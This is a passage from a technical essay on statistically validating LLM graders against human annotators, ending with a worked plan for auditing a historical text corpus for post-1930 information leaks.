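Suppose Ana and Ben label a chunk "leak", Carla labels it "clean" and the model labels it "leak". With Carla left out, the model matches both remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, she and the model each match one of the other two, and the tie counts for both. Over all chunks, the test calculates

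ρ(model) = share of chunks where the model does at least as well as the person

ρ(person) = share of chunks where the person does at least as well as the model

The model beats that person if ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. The margin ε gives the model some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

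On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. With plain prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or on a set of rated news summaries.

The standard version is unsafe when leaks are rare. If three annotators agree perfectly and find leaks in 5 of 100 chunks, the program that always answers "clean" ties with each of them on 95 chunks and loses on 5, so ρ(model) is 0.95 and ρ(person) is 1. The gap is small enough for the program to pass at all three suggested margins. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and propose weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label. The 5 leaks then count as much as the 95 clean chunks, ρ(model) drops to 0.5, and the program fails.

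Another weakness is that poor annotators are easier to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

A follow-up by an overlapping team removes the need for the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels per item, replace one with the model's label, and compare the agreement of the mixed panel with that of the all-human panel. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. With panels of three, the model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

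R(mixed) + 0.1 × (1 − R(human)) > R(human)

where R is usually Krippendorff's alpha. If human agreement is 0.70, for example, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.67. Because alpha corrects for chance, the always-"clean" program does badly here. In the example with 5 leaks in 100 chunks, it would lower agreement from 1 to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. In their default setting, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each model could use its best prompt. High human agreement didn't guarantee that a model would pass. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but putting even the best model on the panel lowered it to 0.61. On an image dataset with known correct labels, the average annotator was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of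 the 36 less accurate ones did.

About 100 items were often enough, but tasks with only two possible labels need more. If 1% of chunks leak, 100 random chunks contain one leak on average, which is too few to test anything. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, since a model that answers at random can pass when agreement falls below 0.1. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. If tired annotators miss half of the leaks, a model that misses the same half will pass.

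### Passing uncertain cases upward

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a grader decline to answer. A cheap model judges each item first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the item gets no verdict. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and the method guarantees that

P(grader agrees with people | grader gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

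with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so the guarantee should hold for at least 90% of possible calibration samples.

One study set the confidence threshold using up to 500 items with human labels. It started with a very strict threshold and relaxed it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate exceeded α, the highest rate it would accept. Suppose 200 of the labelled items clear a threshold and the grader's verdict differs from the human label on 10 of them. The measured disagreement rate is 5%, but the upper limit is nearly 8%, so the threshold is acceptable for α = 10% but not for α = 6%.

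The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. Jung and colleagues show the model example judgements from several annotators, one annotator at a time, and average the probabilities it gives. Confidence is low when the model's answers differ depending on whose examples it saw.

With a target of 90% agreement on pairs of summaries, a sequence of three models gave verdicts on 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 85% on chatbot answers, the sequence gave verdicts on 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4 never met either target when it had to judge every item. It met them only about half the time when its threshold was chosen from the measured disagreement rate without the safety margin.

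Overall agreement is the wrong target for a leak audit, because if 5% of chunks leak, a program that calls every chunk "clean" satisfies a guarantee of 90% agreement without declining to judge any. Researchers would need separate guarantees for "leak" and "clean" verdicts, and the one for "clean" verdicts would take a lot of reading. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of "clean" verdicts are wrong, they would have to read about 2,300 of them and find no leaks.

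The guarantee assumes that the labelled items come from the same distribution as the rest. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Moving from newspapers to scanned books is probably a bigger change than switching chatbots.

A stronger model may add little accuracy, because graders make the same confident errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch used the companies' more expensive models as the second stage, accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen using the labels. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the first-stage decision models. Shared errors don't invalidate Jung and colleagues' guarantee, because their system can decline to answer, but it has to decline more often if confident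 errors are common.

### Grading like a person

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, sorted 54 models by how closely they resembled human graders. Three experts and each model scored 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, which 36 models achieved. Correlation ignores constant harshness or leniency, so the researchers then compared kappas:

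z = (κ(model) − μ) / σ

Here κ(model) is the model's average kappa with the experts, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the experts' kappas with one another. A model with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". The top tier consists of 23 human-like models and 4 super-consistent ones.

Three experts form only three pairs, so σ is an unreliable standard for judging a model. If the pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a model with 0.77 does not count as human-like. If they have 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a model with 0.72 does, although the experts' average is the same. The results also depend on the cutoff for z. Requiring z to be within 0.5 of zero leaves 18 models in the top tier, while allowing 1.96 admits 33, all classed as human-like.

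The tiers also don't carry over well to other tasks. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest z-score in the top tier, 1.45, but in Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench it had the lowest kappa of 21 graders, 0.27. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than working out which of two answers is correct, and an auditor looking for leaks in a corpus has no reference to compare with.

Resembling a person is a questionable goal for a model that audits for leaks. Han and colleagues are unsure whether super-consistent models are more reliable or oversimplify. On a factual question, such as when something became public, a model that is more accurate than the annotators may well be classed as super-consistent.

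### A plan for auditing 100,000 chunks

Suppose a builder has 100,000 chunks of about 500 words from newspapers and books that should contain nothing from after 1930. The builder wants to remove leaks and publish a leakage rate.

The work starts with a written definition of post-cutoff information. It should state that the date of disclosure determines whether information is post-cutoff, that 31 December 1930 is allowed, and how to treat library stamps, vague dates and modernised spelling. Two people then independently label 200 chunks, half of them chosen because a word search suggests post-cutoff content. They revise the definition where their labels disagree, and the builder uses the chunks to adjust the prompt. None of these chunks may appear in the final test.

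Before testing, the builder fixes the prompt, the model version and the settings, and decides how many remaining leaks are acceptable. The auditor then reads all 100,000 chunks and, suppose, flags 3,000. The builder randomly draws 400 of the flagged chunks and 2,000 of the other 97,000, making sure both samples include newspapers and books. The second sample is larger because leaks are rare among unflagged chunks.

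The builder shuffles the two samples together and adds 100 chunks with planted leaks. Two people label every chunk without seeing the auditor's verdict or each other's labels, and a third settles disagreements by looking up the dates. Reading the 2,700 chunks from both stages twice takes 180 hours at 250 words a minute, plus time for looking things up.

Here is one possible result, with approximate 95% intervals. The planted leaks don't enter these figures.

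| Figure to report | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks among 400 flagged chunks (precision) | 280, or 70% | 65–74% |
| Leaks among 2,000 unflagged chunks | 6, or 0.30% | 0.11–0.65% |
| Estimated leaks in all 100,000 chunks | 2,100 + 291 = 2,391, or 2.4% | 2.2–2.8% |
| Recall | 2,100 of 2,391, or 88% | 77–95% |

The builder should also publish the definition, the prompt, the model version, the date of the run, the number of missing verdicts, the two readers' kappa before they settled disagreements, and separate results for newspapers and books. The planted leaks show how far to trust the readers. If the readers missed 10 of the 100, the number of undetected leaks is probably closer to 323 than to 291.

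These results are good enough to publish the rate, but whether the filter is good enough depends on the limit the builder set. If the builder allows leaks in at most 0.5% of the remaining chunks, the estimate of 0.30% is within the limit but the upper end of the interval is not. Finding 18 leaks in 6,000 unflagged chunks would give the same estimate with an upper end of about 0.47%, which is within the limit. Someone still has to read the flagged passage and check the edition before accusing a particular library of misdating a book.

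The builder should recheck the auditor on a fixed set of labelled chunks whenever the model version, prompt or settings change. The set should include the planted leaks as well as the test chunks, because the old auditor had flagged 280 of the 286 leaks in the test chunks. On those chunks alone, a new model that misses a different 12% of leaks would look worse than it is. After a prompt change, the builder should rerun the whole set, not only the cases that led to the change, since *PromptOps* warns that fixing known errors can cause new ones.

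*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends against replacing a grader that gives scores with a new one whose scores no longer distinguish between items. If the new grader ranks the items differently, the paper recommends rescoring everything with it. If the new grader only scores everything higher or lower, the paper recommends adjusting the scores.

A fixed labelled set can't reveal problems with a new source, such as a batch of scanned magazines, so the builder needs fresh labels from that source. Regular sampling makes sense for a corpus that keeps growing. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people relabel about 300 items a week, drawn from each of the grader's possible decisions and weighted towards newer material. The grader is adjusted if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average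 human rater, and a person must approve the new rubric before it replaces the old one.
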